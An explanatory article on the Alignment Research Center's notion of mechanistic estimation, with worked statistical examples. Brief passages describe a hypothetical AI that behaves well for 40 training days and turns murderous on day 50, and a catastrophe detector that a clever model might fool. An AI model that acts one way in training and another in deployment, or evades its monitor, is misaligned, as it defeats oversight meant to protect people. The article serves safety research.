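# What "mechanistic" means in mechanistic estimation: the rule against extrapolating from observed to unobserved behaviour

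## Estimating how a neural network behaves on average

Mechanistic estimation means predicting how a neural network behaves by calculating from its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. The usual alternative is to run the network on many trial inputs and average the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has worked on such calculations since 2022. Its researchers call an estimate "mechanistic" only if it does not rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. They most want to estimate the chance that a powerful AI system does something catastrophic, which may be too small to detect in any practical number of trials.

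### A network as a function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might encode an image, a board position or a passage of text. The network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on the network's input, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

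The simple function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and 4. On the input (1, 2), the sum is 3 + 8 = 11, and the activation is also 11. On (1, −2), the sum is 3 − 8 = −5, and the activation is 0. The kink at zero makes the network's average output hard to work out. Without it, the network would be a single matrix multiplication, and multiplying the average input by that matrix would give the average output.

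If a matrix W holds the weights of a layer, one row per neuron, then a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) computes

M(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)).

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of this form, called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. One of the paper's main test cases has four hidden layers and 256 neurons in every layer, so its five matrices contain 327,680 weights. Large language models have a more complex design and far more weights, but they too are functions completely determined by their weights. In principle, the weights are a full description of what a network does on every input, but it is hard to extract facts about the network's behaviour from them.

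The weights come from training. A loss function scores each output, with higher numbers for worse outputs, and training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, each step uses a rough estimate of that average from a small batch of examples. Machine learning therefore already relies on estimating averages, and practitioners almost always do this by sampling.

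### The estimation problem

The input distribution, D, gives every input a probability. The expected value of a function f under D, written E[f(x)], is the average of f(x) over all inputs, with each input weighted by its probability. The problem is to find E[f(x)], given the network's weights, the distribution D and a function f that depends on the network's output.

Wu and colleagues draw each number in the input independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Eric Neyman (2025), in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, uses strings of random bits, with every string equally likely. This can also represent realistic inputs, because the function can begin with a generative model that turns the random bits into, say, a picture of an animal, which is then the input to the network under study.

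With 100 input bits, the expected value is a plain average over 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that ran a billion cases per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all, so the average has to be estimated.

The function f can be the loss, but for safety a catastrophe detector is more interesting. Neyman pairs an AI model M with a second program C, which returns 1 if M's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Then f(x) = C(M(x)), and because f(x) is always 0 or 1, its average E[f(x)] is the probability of catastrophe. Developers who could estimate this probability well could train M to lower it while shifting the input distribution D towards the kinds of input that raise it. Neyman points out that C may take far longer to run than M, which could make it impractical to run the detector on every output after release.

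A good detector is hard to build, because a sufficiently clever model might fool it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) grants that defining the catastrophe remains a separate problem. But given the distribution, the model and a definition of the bad event, the probability of that event is a purely formal question, and ARC works mostly on this question.

The algorithms of Wu and colleagues take the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over its inputs. Much of deep learning theory instead averages over the random choice of weights, and so describes what a typical network does. The researchers average over different sets of weights only when they score the accuracy of their estimates.

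### The sampling estimate

The standard method draws m inputs independently from D, runs each one through the network and takes the mean:

estimate = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₘ)) / m.

This is the sampling estimate, also known as simple Monte Carlo. The usual measure of its quality is the mean squared error: the squared gap between estimate and truth, averaged over all the sets of draws one might have made. For sampling it has a very simple form,

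mean squared error = Var(f) / m,

where Var(f), the variance of f, is the average squared distance of f(x) from its own expected value.

The lecture notes *Monte Carlo error I* prove that the typical error of an average over m independent draws shrinks as 1/√m. Each draw has the right expected value, so the average is unbiased and its error comes entirely from variance. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of m draws has variance m · Var(f). Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², leaving Var(f)/m. The typical error is the square root of this, so making the estimate ten times as accurate requires a hundred times as many draws.

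For the neuron with weights 3 and 4 and Gaussian inputs, the true average activation is about 1.995 and the variance is about 8.52. An estimate from a hundred draws has a typical error of 0.29, about 15 per cent of the true average. Ten thousand draws reduce the error to 0.029. For a detector that returns 1 with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). If one output in a hundred is catastrophic, ten thousand draws estimate that probability with a typical error of about 0.001.

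The formula does not include the number of possible inputs or the number of weights. Ten thousand draws work as well for 2¹⁰⁰ inputs as for 2²⁰, provided the variance is the same. The person sampling only needs to run the network and see its outputs, not understand how it works. They can also estimate the variance, which is usually unknown in advance, from the same draws. Any rival method has to compete with sampling, which needs so little information.

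Taking m draws requires m runs of the network. In an MLP with n neurons per layer, the number of multiplications per run grows as n². Wu and colleagues scale their networks so that the output variance stays roughly constant. A mean squared error of ε² then takes about 1/ε² draws and computing time proportional to n²/ε², which is the baseline ARC tries to beat.

We can also calculate the little neuron's average output from its two weights and the input distribution, without running any inputs through it. When its two inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is Gaussian too, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian centred on zero is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which gives 5/2.507 ≈ 1.995. Wu and colleagues compare this with solving a definite integral by formula, which is better than approximating it by evaluating the function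 at random points when a formula exists. An exact calculation is usually infeasible for a whole network, so they approximate it by carrying summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer (cumulant propagation). The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a short account of the same work, describes this as reading behaviour "directly from the weights", and adds that the method so far depends on the weights being random, as they are before training starts.

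### ARC and the word "mechanistic"

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Its staff page lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on resuming the post of executive director, Christiano describes the gap that ARC hopes to close. The language model GPT-5.6 solves a large share of random mathematics problems from a simple distribution, but nobody can predict that share by analysing how the model works, so one has to run it and count. Christiano argues that in mathematics and physics, people have nearly always ended up explaining such surprises well enough that calculation and experiment roughly agree.

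ARC first called this kind of calculation "heuristic". Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed the heuristic estimator, a program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof, a heuristic estimator always gives a number, and revises it when given a better argument. Their leading example is the count of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If one knows of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", one multiplies the two probabilities and expects about N/(ln N)² pairs. The paper already distinguishes this kind of reasoning from experiment, in which one observes many twin primes and infers that they go on forever without having a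 reason why they should. ARC now uses the word "mechanistic" to draw this distinction.

The two terms grew closer in meaning over the next few years. In July 2023 Mark Xu, one of the paper's three authors, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that by a "mechanism" he meant something closely related to a heuristic argument. Xu discussed an AI that checks the date every day and turns murderous on day 50, but is trained only on the first 40 days. Any honest argument for why it behaves well in training has to include the step that the date check gives the same result on each of those days. That step is part of the mechanism, although nothing in the AI's behaviour up to day 40 would reveal it.

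In a 2025 footnote, Neyman said he was using "mechanistic" where the 2022 paper had used "heuristic", because he thought the new word conveyed the goal slightly better. He gave no further reason, but one may be that "heuristic" suggests any serviceable rule of thumb, which includes sampling. According to Neyman, a mechanistic estimator works deductively from the network's structure and identifies why the average is what it is. Sampling gives grounds to infer that some reason exists, but doesn't reveal it.

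This is an informal description, and Neyman acknowledges that "We do not have a formal definition". The lack of one matters because ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, asks for an estimator that is as fast as sampling, as accurate as sampling, and mechanistic. The first two requirements are precise, but ordinary sampling already meets them. Only the third makes the conjecture interesting, and there is no agreed test for it. Neyman says ARC's researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the conjecture to guide their work.

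Hilton took much the same line in October 2025, when a listener asked what it means to estimate something mechanistically. He replied that there was no formal definition, though one would make life much easier. But he said that very few edge cases remained, and that in most cases he and his colleagues could say with some confidence whether a method qualified. They ask whether the method ever generalised from one example to another without identifying why. He conceded that outsiders could not yet apply the notion and check the verdict. Agreement among a few people who work together every day is weak evidence that a concept is precise, because a shared habit of mind would also produce it.

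The fullest statement so far of what "mechanistic" means is in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, another researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Winer gives the working definition that people at ARC usually offer, a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour, and warns that readers will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. "Heuristic" now has a narrower meaning. It describes a single quantitative approximation that someone adopts without necessarily having a rigorous justification, such as treating two quantities as independent. A mechanistic estimate typically chains many such steps together, so it need not be proven and can be badly wrong. It also need not be understandable to a person, which sets ARC's usage apart from that of most researchers in "mechanistic interpretability", who want to make the workings of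 networks intelligible to people.

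## The rule: checked cases speak only for themselves

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer writes that one must never assume that "the input-output behavior you haven't seen looks like the behavior you have seen". Winer applies this to "any object", which includes a single neuron or an elaborate function derived from the network. An object's input-output behaviour is the output it gives for each input. One may run inputs through the network and use every result, but may not treat those results as evidence about inputs that nobody has run.

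### Three statements of the rule

Hilton's version allows a result to carry over to an unchecked case if someone can name the reason why it should. For example, if a network is known to ignore the last bit of its input, anyone who runs it on one string of bits also knows its output on the string that differs only in the last bit. When we sample and get a large number, he explained, we assume that whatever made it large is also present in other examples, although we have not identified what that is. ARC rejects this step when no such reason is given.

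Winer's version also permits this, because its "never" applies only to what we "assume", and we worked out the second output from the network's structure. The two versions therefore agree, but Hilton's is easier to apply to a doubtful method because it specifies what would make a generalisation acceptable.

Neyman's version, which contrasts deduction from structure with induction from cases, is stricter. An estimator that answers 0 for every network without looking at the weights satisfies Winer's rule, because it draws no conclusions from checked cases, and Hilton's, because it never generalises. But Neyman also wants the estimator to find why the average is what it is, and the constant 0 isn't based on any reason. A mechanistic estimate therefore has to come from the structure as well as avoid extrapolation. In practice, this estimator isn't a problem for ARC, because sampling easily beats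 it on any network whose average is far from zero.

The versions also differ in scope. Neyman and Hilton mostly discuss the outputs of a whole network, so a narrow reading of their wording would allow calculating through half of the network and sampling the rest. Winer's version rules this out because it applies to "any object".

### The rule as a formula

Suppose a function f has N possible inputs, all equally likely, and we have run it on a set S of m different inputs. For every other input x we have a default guess p(x), which comes from what we know about the structure of f. Then

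mechanistic estimate = (1/N) · [sum of f(x) over S + sum of p(x) over all other inputs],

sampling estimate = (1/m) · [sum of f(x) over S].

When m of N inputs are checked, each checked input counts in the mechanistic estimate only as one case among N. In the sampling estimate, it also represents N/m − 1 unchecked inputs.

Sampling is a special case of the first formula, in which the default guess for every unchecked input is the average of the checked outputs. If we call that average a, the formula becomes (1/N) · [m·a + (N − m)·a] = a, which is the sampling estimate. Under the rule, the default guess p(x) may come from the weights, the input distribution or an argument about them. It may depend on the outputs in S only if we can name a reason that connects x to one of the inputs we checked.

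The formula also shows that each check helps very little when N is large. With 100 input bits, a billion checks replace fewer than one in 10²¹ of the default guesses, so the quality of the estimate depends almost entirely on the guesses. Good guesses can give a more accurate estimate than any feasible sample, but more checking hardly helps if the guesses are bad.

### A hundred checked inputs

Neyman illustrates the difference with a network that takes n bits. Suppose a simple argument from the network's structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output and no other information. The argument might be mean propagation, which computes each layer's average activations from the previous layer's averages and ignores correlations. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Neyman holds that the estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the checked outputs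 add up to 100 and the rest still count as 0. The sampling estimate from the same inputs is 100/100 = 1.

For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. The mechanistic estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.000095, and the sampling estimate is still 1.

The mechanistic estimate looks unreasonable if the inputs were drawn at random, because a hundred outputs of 1 in a row are then excellent evidence that the network nearly always returns 1. Neyman accepts that random samples are usually representative. The estimate is low because nobody has yet found a reason for those outputs. If the network does always return 1, Neyman believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

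It is easy to construct a network like this, together with its explanation. Suppose the last step multiplies two numbers, each of which is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half. Mean propagation treats the two numbers as unrelated and multiplies their averages, which gives 0 × 0 = 0. Now suppose the two numbers are always equal, even though they are computed by different-looking parts of the network. Their product is then always 1, because (−1) × (−1) = 1 × 1 = 1. A proof that the two parts agree would justify the answer 1 without any runs. The hundred ones are a strong hint that such a proof is worth looking for, but they can't replace it.

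A weaker explanation can justify an answer in between. Suppose we know only that the output depends on the first 6 of the 20 bits. There are 64 patterns of 6 bits, and each check now determines the output for all 16,384 inputs with the same pattern. If the hundred checked inputs include all 64 patterns, the mechanistic estimate is exactly 1. If they include only 50, the estimate is 50/64, or about 0.78.

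Neyman gives a similar example in which structure and chance both matter. A circuit has 100 input bits but depends only on the first 10, and it happens to return 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible patterns. The explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but it doesn't have to account for the 49 per cent, which is an accident, so the estimator has to run the patterns to get that figure. If there is time for only 512 of them, Neyman recommends checking those and counting the remaining 512 as 50/50. This is the same formula with N = 1,024, m = 512 and p(x) = 1/2.

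If the 1,024 outputs are as irregular as coin flips, the mechanistic estimate has a typical error of about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for the average of 512 random draws. This fits Neyman's expectation of a modest advantage at that point. The gap is much wider with time for 1,024 runs. The mechanistic estimate is then exact, but 1,024 random draws still have a typical error of about 0.016, because some patterns are drawn more than once and others are never drawn.

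### Counting prime factors

Winer's example, which involves no neural network, is to estimate the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824). To find λ(i), count the prime factors of i, including repeats: an even count gives +1 and an odd count gives −1. The number 10 = 2 × 5 has two prime factors, so λ(10) = +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The number 1 has none, so λ(1) = +1.

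Winer makes two heuristic assumptions. One is that λ is +1 about half the time, which makes the default guess 0. The other is that the values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so learning one doesn't change the guess for any other. After m checks, the mechanistic estimate is the sum of the checked values divided by 2³⁰. The sampling estimate divides by m instead.

Of the first twenty numbers, which can be checked by hand, eight (1, 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and 16) have an even number of prime factors and twelve have an odd number, so their values add up to −4. Dividing this sum by 20 gives −0.2, which would mean that only 40 per cent of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even count. Dividing it by 2³⁰ gives about −0.0000000037, which leaves the estimated share at almost exactly 50 per cent.

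Each checked value moves the estimated average of λ by 1/2³⁰. The share of numbers with an even count is (1 + average)/2, so it moves by half as much. In the post, Winer asks for the share and defines S as the average, but then gives the shift in S as half of 1/2³⁰, which is the shift in the share. This slip doesn't affect the argument.

Winer calls the values "subjectively uncorrelated" and explains subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler would put 50 per cent on the trillionth digit of π being even, although the digit is already determined. The values are also fixed facts of arithmetic, but learning that one large number has an odd count of prime factors would not change the gambler's bet on another large number.

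If the assumptions are right, the guess of 0 is very accurate before anyone checks a single number. The total of N fair coin flips, scored +1 and −1, is typically about √N away from zero, so the average is about 1/√N away. For N = 2³⁰, the guess is therefore typically off by about 1/32,768, or 0.00003, and checking ten thousand of the numbers barely improves it. An average over ten thousand random draws has a typical error of 0.01, more than 300 times the error of the guess. To match the guess's accuracy, sampling would need about 2³⁰ draws, as many as there are numbers in the range.

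If the assumptions are wrong, sampling does better than the mechanistic estimate. Suppose the true average were 0.1. A few thousand random draws would reveal this, but a million random checks would move the mechanistic estimate only from 0 to about 0.0001. Winer concedes that the estimator "could have terrible performance". ARC replies that if independence fails, some argument explains the failure, and the estimator could take this argument as advice and correct itself. That is a conjecture about which explanations exist, and the formula doesn't support it.

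### Choosing the checked points at random

In Winer's example, the checked numbers can be 1 to m, or m numbers chosen at random. Winer explicitly allows using randomness to choose which parts of a system to examine more closely. Assuming that the unexamined parts look the same would break the rule.

The same computer runs can therefore serve either method, so knowing only which inputs were run is not enough to tell which method was used. For example, we could draw ten thousand different numbers at random and add up their Liouville values. Dividing the sum by ten thousand gives a sampling estimate, while dividing it by 2³⁰ gives a mechanistic estimate in which every number not drawn counts as 0 by default.

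Neyman offers a simpler test, which is whether the algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. He calls it "not entirely correct", and Winer's example shows why. The test would reject the mechanistic estimator that picks its ten thousand numbers at random. It would also pass someone who worked through the numbers from 1 to 20 in order and concluded that 40 per cent of all numbers have an even count of prime factors. That person still extrapolated from checked cases to unchecked ones, with less justification than a random sample would have given.

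### What mathematicians have proved about the Liouville function

The assumption that λ averages zero has been proved in the limit. Wang and Yi (2026) recall in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* that the average of λ up to N tends to 0 as N grows, and that this is equivalent to the prime number theorem, the classical result on how thinly the primes are spread. Strictly speaking, though, this limit implies nothing about the range up to 2³⁰.

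Independence is harder. Winer says in a footnote that it is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it also covers a generalisation to a wider family of functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it one day later, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the footnote were right, independence would now be a theorem.

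But the Riemann hypothesis is about size. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that, for primes, the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far their count can stray from its expected value. For the Liouville function, it is equivalent to the statement that the total of λ up to N grows more slowly than N^(1/2+ε) for every positive ε. The total of N coin flips grows at about the same rate, which may be why the footnote mentions independence. But a small total does not make the terms independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … has a running total that never exceeds 1, yet each term determines the next.

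The closest precise statement of independence is a conjecture that Sarvadaman Chowla made in 1965. It says that if you multiply the value of λ at n by its values at fixed distances from n, the average of the product over all n up to N tends to 0 for every choice of distinct distances. *Odd order cases of Chowla's averages over arbitrary rectangles* (Huo, Lian and Ouyang, 2026) still presents this as a conjecture in a version dated December 1, eleven days after the release of Alpöge's proof. The case of a single value is again the prime number theorem. OpenAI proved the case of two values in a manuscript that Wang and Yi date to September 24, 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture* (2026) describes all cases with three or more values as open.

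The two-value theorem covers much of what "uncorrelated" should mean. In the long run, knowing whether a number has an even count of prime factors does not help predict whether the next number does, and the same holds for any other fixed gap. Wang and Yi prove the stronger result that, in the long run, even the exact number of prime factors of one number is independent of the exact number for the next. Huo and colleagues report that Terence Tao and Joni Teräväinen proved a version of Chowla's conjecture for products of an odd number of values, with smaller numbers given more weight in the average. Full independence among any number of values, with ordinary averages, remains a presumption.

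But Winer's estimate doesn't need full independence. Its error is the total of the unchecked values divided by N, so it is accurate whenever that total is small compared with N. The Riemann hypothesis implies this for large N if the checks cover only a small part of the range, although in this form it gives no definite bound at 2³⁰. The estimate is therefore better supported than the independence assumption Winer used to derive it.

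Taken literally, independence is false. Multiplying a number by a prime adds one prime factor, so λ(pn) = −λ(n) for every prime p, an identity that Huo and colleagues use in their proof. Once we know that λ(5) = −1, we also know that λ(10) = +1, λ(20) = −1 and λ(40) = +1, without factorising 10, 20 or 40. Hilton's version permits this kind of step, because the identity gives a reason to infer the unchecked values from the checked one.

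The identity also improves the estimate. If we start from any odd number and keep doubling it until it passes 2³⁰, the values of λ along the way alternate between +1 and −1, so they cancel in pairs and leave either nothing or a single value. Every number up to 2³⁰ belongs to exactly one such chain, so the total is the sum of the values left over, of which there are about 358 million, a third of the original number. If we presume that these values are uncorrelated, the expected error of the guess 0 falls by about 40 per cent, and we have still not checked anything. The presumption of independence is meant to be used this way, as a starting point that we revise as soon as someone points out a connection.

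### A pattern that held for 906 million numbers

The Liouville function also provides a famous example of a pattern that failed after a very long run. The sum of its values from 1 to n is 0 at n = 2 and −4 at n = 20. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that this sum is never positive from n = 2 onwards. The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257, where the sum is 1.

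This counterexample lies within the range of Winer's example. Someone who checked the first 84 per cent of the numbers up to 2³⁰ would find no exception from n = 2 onwards, but would be wrong to expect none in the rest.

Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 without identifying a specific number at which it fails. His argument used the points where the zeta function equals zero. The running total has a steady downward trend that grows in proportion to √n, plus one oscillation for each pair of these zeros. When enough of the oscillations line up, they outweigh the trend and the total rises above zero. This explains why the total stayed negative for so long and why it eventually didn't, which nobody could have learned just by watching it stay negative. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980.

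Pólya's conjecture is also a problem for the presumption of independence. If the values were coin flips, the chance of the total staying at or below zero for that long would be about 1 in 38,000, so a mathematician who trusted the coin-flip model would have expected a counterexample far earlier. The model is good enough for estimating the average, because the downward pull is tiny compared with n, but it predicts the sign of the total poorly unless it accounts for that pull.

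The example is also weaker evidence against random sampling than it might seem. Pólya's pattern was a claim about every n, based on cases taken in order. A random sample of values of n below 2³⁰ would probably have contained few or no positive totals, and it would have been correct to conclude that the total is almost never positive. The error is in going from "almost never" to "never", which hardly affects an average but matters a great deal if a single exception would be a catastrophe.

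## Four inferences the rule forbids

Winer's post for the Alignment Research Center lists four inferences that a mechanistic estimator must never make. Each of them goes from a handful of samples, typically a hundred, to a claim about an average or a correlation. The list starts with the loss of a whole model, then moves to pairs of neurons and then to quantities derived from the model on paper. Winer gives no worked figures, but it is easy to construct cases where each inference goes badly wrong.

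### Low loss on a hundred inputs

The most familiar of these inferences is that a model with a low loss on 100 random inputs has a low average loss over all inputs. Suppose the loss is 100,000 on one input in 100,000 and 0.01 on the rest. The rare inputs add 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 to the average, so the true average is about 1.01. A sample of 100 inputs will nearly always miss them and give an average of 0.01, which is about a hundred times too low.

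If a fraction p of the inputs is bad, each independent draw misses them with probability 1 − p. For m draws,

chance of missing every bad input = (1 − p)ᵐ ≈ e^(−pm).

With p = 1/100,000 and m = 100, the chance of seeing no bad input is 99.9 per cent. It is still 37 per cent after 100,000 draws, and it takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

If one of the hundred draws is bad, the sample average jumps to about 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. A hundred draws can therefore give 0.01 or roughly 1,000 (or, very rarely, a multiple of that), but nothing near the true mean of 1.01. Sampling is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. But its typical error is about 32, so answering 0 without drawing anything would do better. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take ten million draws. Wu and colleagues similarly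 note that averaging N samples to estimate a rare event's probability is worse than guessing zero once that probability drops below 1/N.

Nothing in the hundred draws indicates this. People normally estimate the variance from the same draws, but here all hundred losses are identical, so the estimated variance and error are both zero, while the true variance is about 100,000. A statistician who knew an upper limit on the loss could allow for unseen cases, but no one can learn that limit from the sample.

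With batches of 100 examples, 999 out of 1,000 training steps would adjust the weights as if the bad inputs did not exist. Wu and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent may never sample an even rarer event. If it doesn't, the event will have had no effect on the finished model, however high the loss on it would be.

The rule allows an argument from the network's structure instead. Suppose an analysis of the weights shows that the loss jumps to 100,000 exactly when a certain weighted sum of the inputs exceeds 4.265, and that this sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum exceeds 4.265 with probability 1 in 100,000, so the estimator can calculate the average of 1.01 without running the network on any inputs.

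A threshold like this may be very hard to find in a real network. A mechanistic estimator that missed it could also output 0.01 and be just as wrong. But it would have to derive that estimate from something other than the hundred runs, and it could not use those runs as evidence that no such threshold exists.

### Two neurons that seem to move together

Suppose neuron A in layer 6 and neuron B in layer 8 are correlated on 100 sampled inputs. Winer forbids concluding that they are correlated on the whole input distribution. A sample can show a correlation that doesn't exist across the distribution, or miss one that does. The correlation is the covariance of the two activations (the average product of their deviations from their own means) divided by both standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated neurons.

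False alarms come from looking at many pairs. According to *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), the squared sample correlation of two independent Gaussian variables, measured over n samples, follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. For n = 100, the sample correlation is typically about 0.1 in size and exceeds 0.4 in size for about 37 pairs in a million. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs. Even if every neuron in one layer were independent of every neuron in the other, dozens of pairs would look clearly related, and the strongest correlation would be around 0.47.

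*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this well-known statistical problem with 60 observations of one variable and up to 6,399 unrelated variables. With all 6,399, the same beta formula gives a largest sample correlation of typically about 0.48.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. It compares the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with each sentence's label, "positive" or "negative". Some components correlate with the label at the usual 5 per cent significance level, although a network with random weights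 has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for multiple comparisons, and the correlations would probably not be significant with it. For a million pairs of neurons and 100 samples, the correction raises the correlation threshold from 0.4 to about 0.51, which removes nearly all the false alarms. Sampling can therefore handle this error if people are careful, but a stricter threshold does not help with the opposite error, missing a real correlation.

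Consider two neurons with a hidden link:

A = a + K·t,

B = b + K·t.

Here a and b are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal t is 1 on one input in a million and 0 on all others, and K is 10,000. The variance of t is almost exactly one millionth, so K·t has a variance of 10,000² / 1,000,000 = 100. Each neuron then has a variance of 101, the covariance is 100, and the true correlation is 100/101, or about 0.99.

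A hundred samples miss the signal 99.99 per cent of the time. When that happens, they contain only a and b, and the sample correlation is 0, give or take 0.1. The mistake matters if a later part of the network multiplies A by B. The average of that product is 100, but the average over a hundred samples will almost certainly be close to 0.

The rule permits calculating the covariance from the weights. If the weights show that both neurons receive t multiplied by 10,000, and that t is 1 on one input in a million, we can calculate the covariance of 100 without any runs. If nobody has found a link between two neurons, the presumption of independence sets their covariance to 0. This default is correct for the 37 unrelated pairs, whose sample covariances were not 0.

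For A and B, the default is as wrong as the sample until someone points out t. But someone who trusts the sample has a reason to doubt the link, because a hundred observations seem to count against it, and the default gives no such reason.

### Draws from a calculated distribution

The next inference is easier to mistake for a mechanistic one. Suppose someone calculates the distribution of layer-4 activations using only the weights and the input distribution. They draw 100 sets of activations from this distribution, run each set through the later layers, and measure the correlation between neuron A in layer 6 and neuron B in layer 8. Although no actual input has passed through the network, Winer forbids concluding that the correlation holds in general, because this assumes that the later layers treat all other layer-4 activations as they treated these 100.

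In the hidden link example, suppose the signal t already appears in layer 4, and the calculation has correctly found that t is 1 with a probability of one in a million. If the person takes a hundred draws from the calculated distribution, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that t is 0 in all of them, just as with a hundred real inputs, and the draws will again suggest a correlation near 0. The correct answer of 0.99 follows from facts the person already has, but by sampling they discard what the calculation found.

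Under the rule, an estimator should calculate the covariance from the distribution itself instead of inferring it from samples. If two layer-4 activations are independent with variance 1, and two later sums weight them by (3, 4) and (4, −3), the covariance of the sums is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. This result is exact, whereas a hundred draws would typically give a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative.

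The kink in ReLU makes the arithmetic harder, but formulas exist for that too. Wu and colleagues use a series that gives the covariance of two activations from the means, variances and covariance of the Gaussian sums they are computed from. If two sums have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1, their activations after ReLU have a correlation of about 0.076. An estimate of that correlation from a hundred random draws would have the wrong sign more than one time in five.

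"Exact" describes only the step from the distribution to the covariance. If the calculated distribution of layer 4 is wrong, the covariance may be wrong too. For instance, a Gaussian summary of layer 4 could include the fact that t has a variance of one millionth, but not that all of this variance comes from one input in a million. The variance is enough to get the covariance of A and B right, but it may not be enough if a later neuron responds only to very large values. A mechanistic estimate can therefore be badly wrong here too, but the error comes from an approximation that someone chose and can refine.

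Sampling first and calculating afterwards also breaks the rule. Hilton describes researchers who tried this on small language models to estimate the probability that a model would give its highest score to a particular rare word. They ran the model on a sample of inputs, modelled the scores with a Gaussian distribution, and calculated the probability from that. The Gaussian matched the bulk of the scores but not the extreme values, which matter most for a rare event. The method assumes that unseen scores have the same mean and covariance as the observed ones, and that they follow the same Gaussian far beyond anything in the sample.

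### The average of an object built from the model

Winer's last example is a "ridiculously complicated object" that someone constructs mechanistically from the model. The forbidden inference is that its average over 100 samples equals its average over all inputs. Statisticians often use objects of this kind to make sampling more accurate. In the method of control variates, they choose a simpler function h that resembles f and has an average they can calculate. They then write

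f = h + (f − h), so E[f] = E[h] + E[f − h].

They calculate E[h] and estimate the average of the remainder, f − h, by sampling. If h is close to f, the remainder varies little, so a few samples are enough.

The small neuron with weights 3 and 4 is an example. It computes ReLU(z), where z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The average of z/2 is exactly 0, because both inputs average 0, so only |z|/2 needs sampling. This half-mechanistic method reduces the variance from 8.52 to 2.27 and nearly halves the typical error of a hundred draws, from 0.29 to 0.15.

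Calculating the mean of h exactly and sampling only the remainder, f − h, can still fail in the same way as plain sampling. Suppose the loss f is 0.01 on ordinary inputs and 100,000 on one input in 100,000, while h is 0.01 everywhere. The remainder is 0 on every ordinary input, so there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a hundred draws will all show a remainder of 0 and the estimate will be 0.01 instead of 1.01. The estimate will then look better supported than it is, because the calculation for h is correct and h matched f on all hundred draws.

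A mechanistic estimator may use the same h and the same checks, but has to weight them differently. With N equally likely inputs, of which m different ones have been checked,

control variate estimate = E[h] + (1/m) · [sum of f(x) − h(x) over the checked inputs],

mechanistic estimate = E[h] + (1/N) · [sum of f(x) − h(x) over the checked inputs].

The mechanistic estimate defaults to h(x). Improving on it requires an explanation of the remainder, such as the threshold at 4.265.

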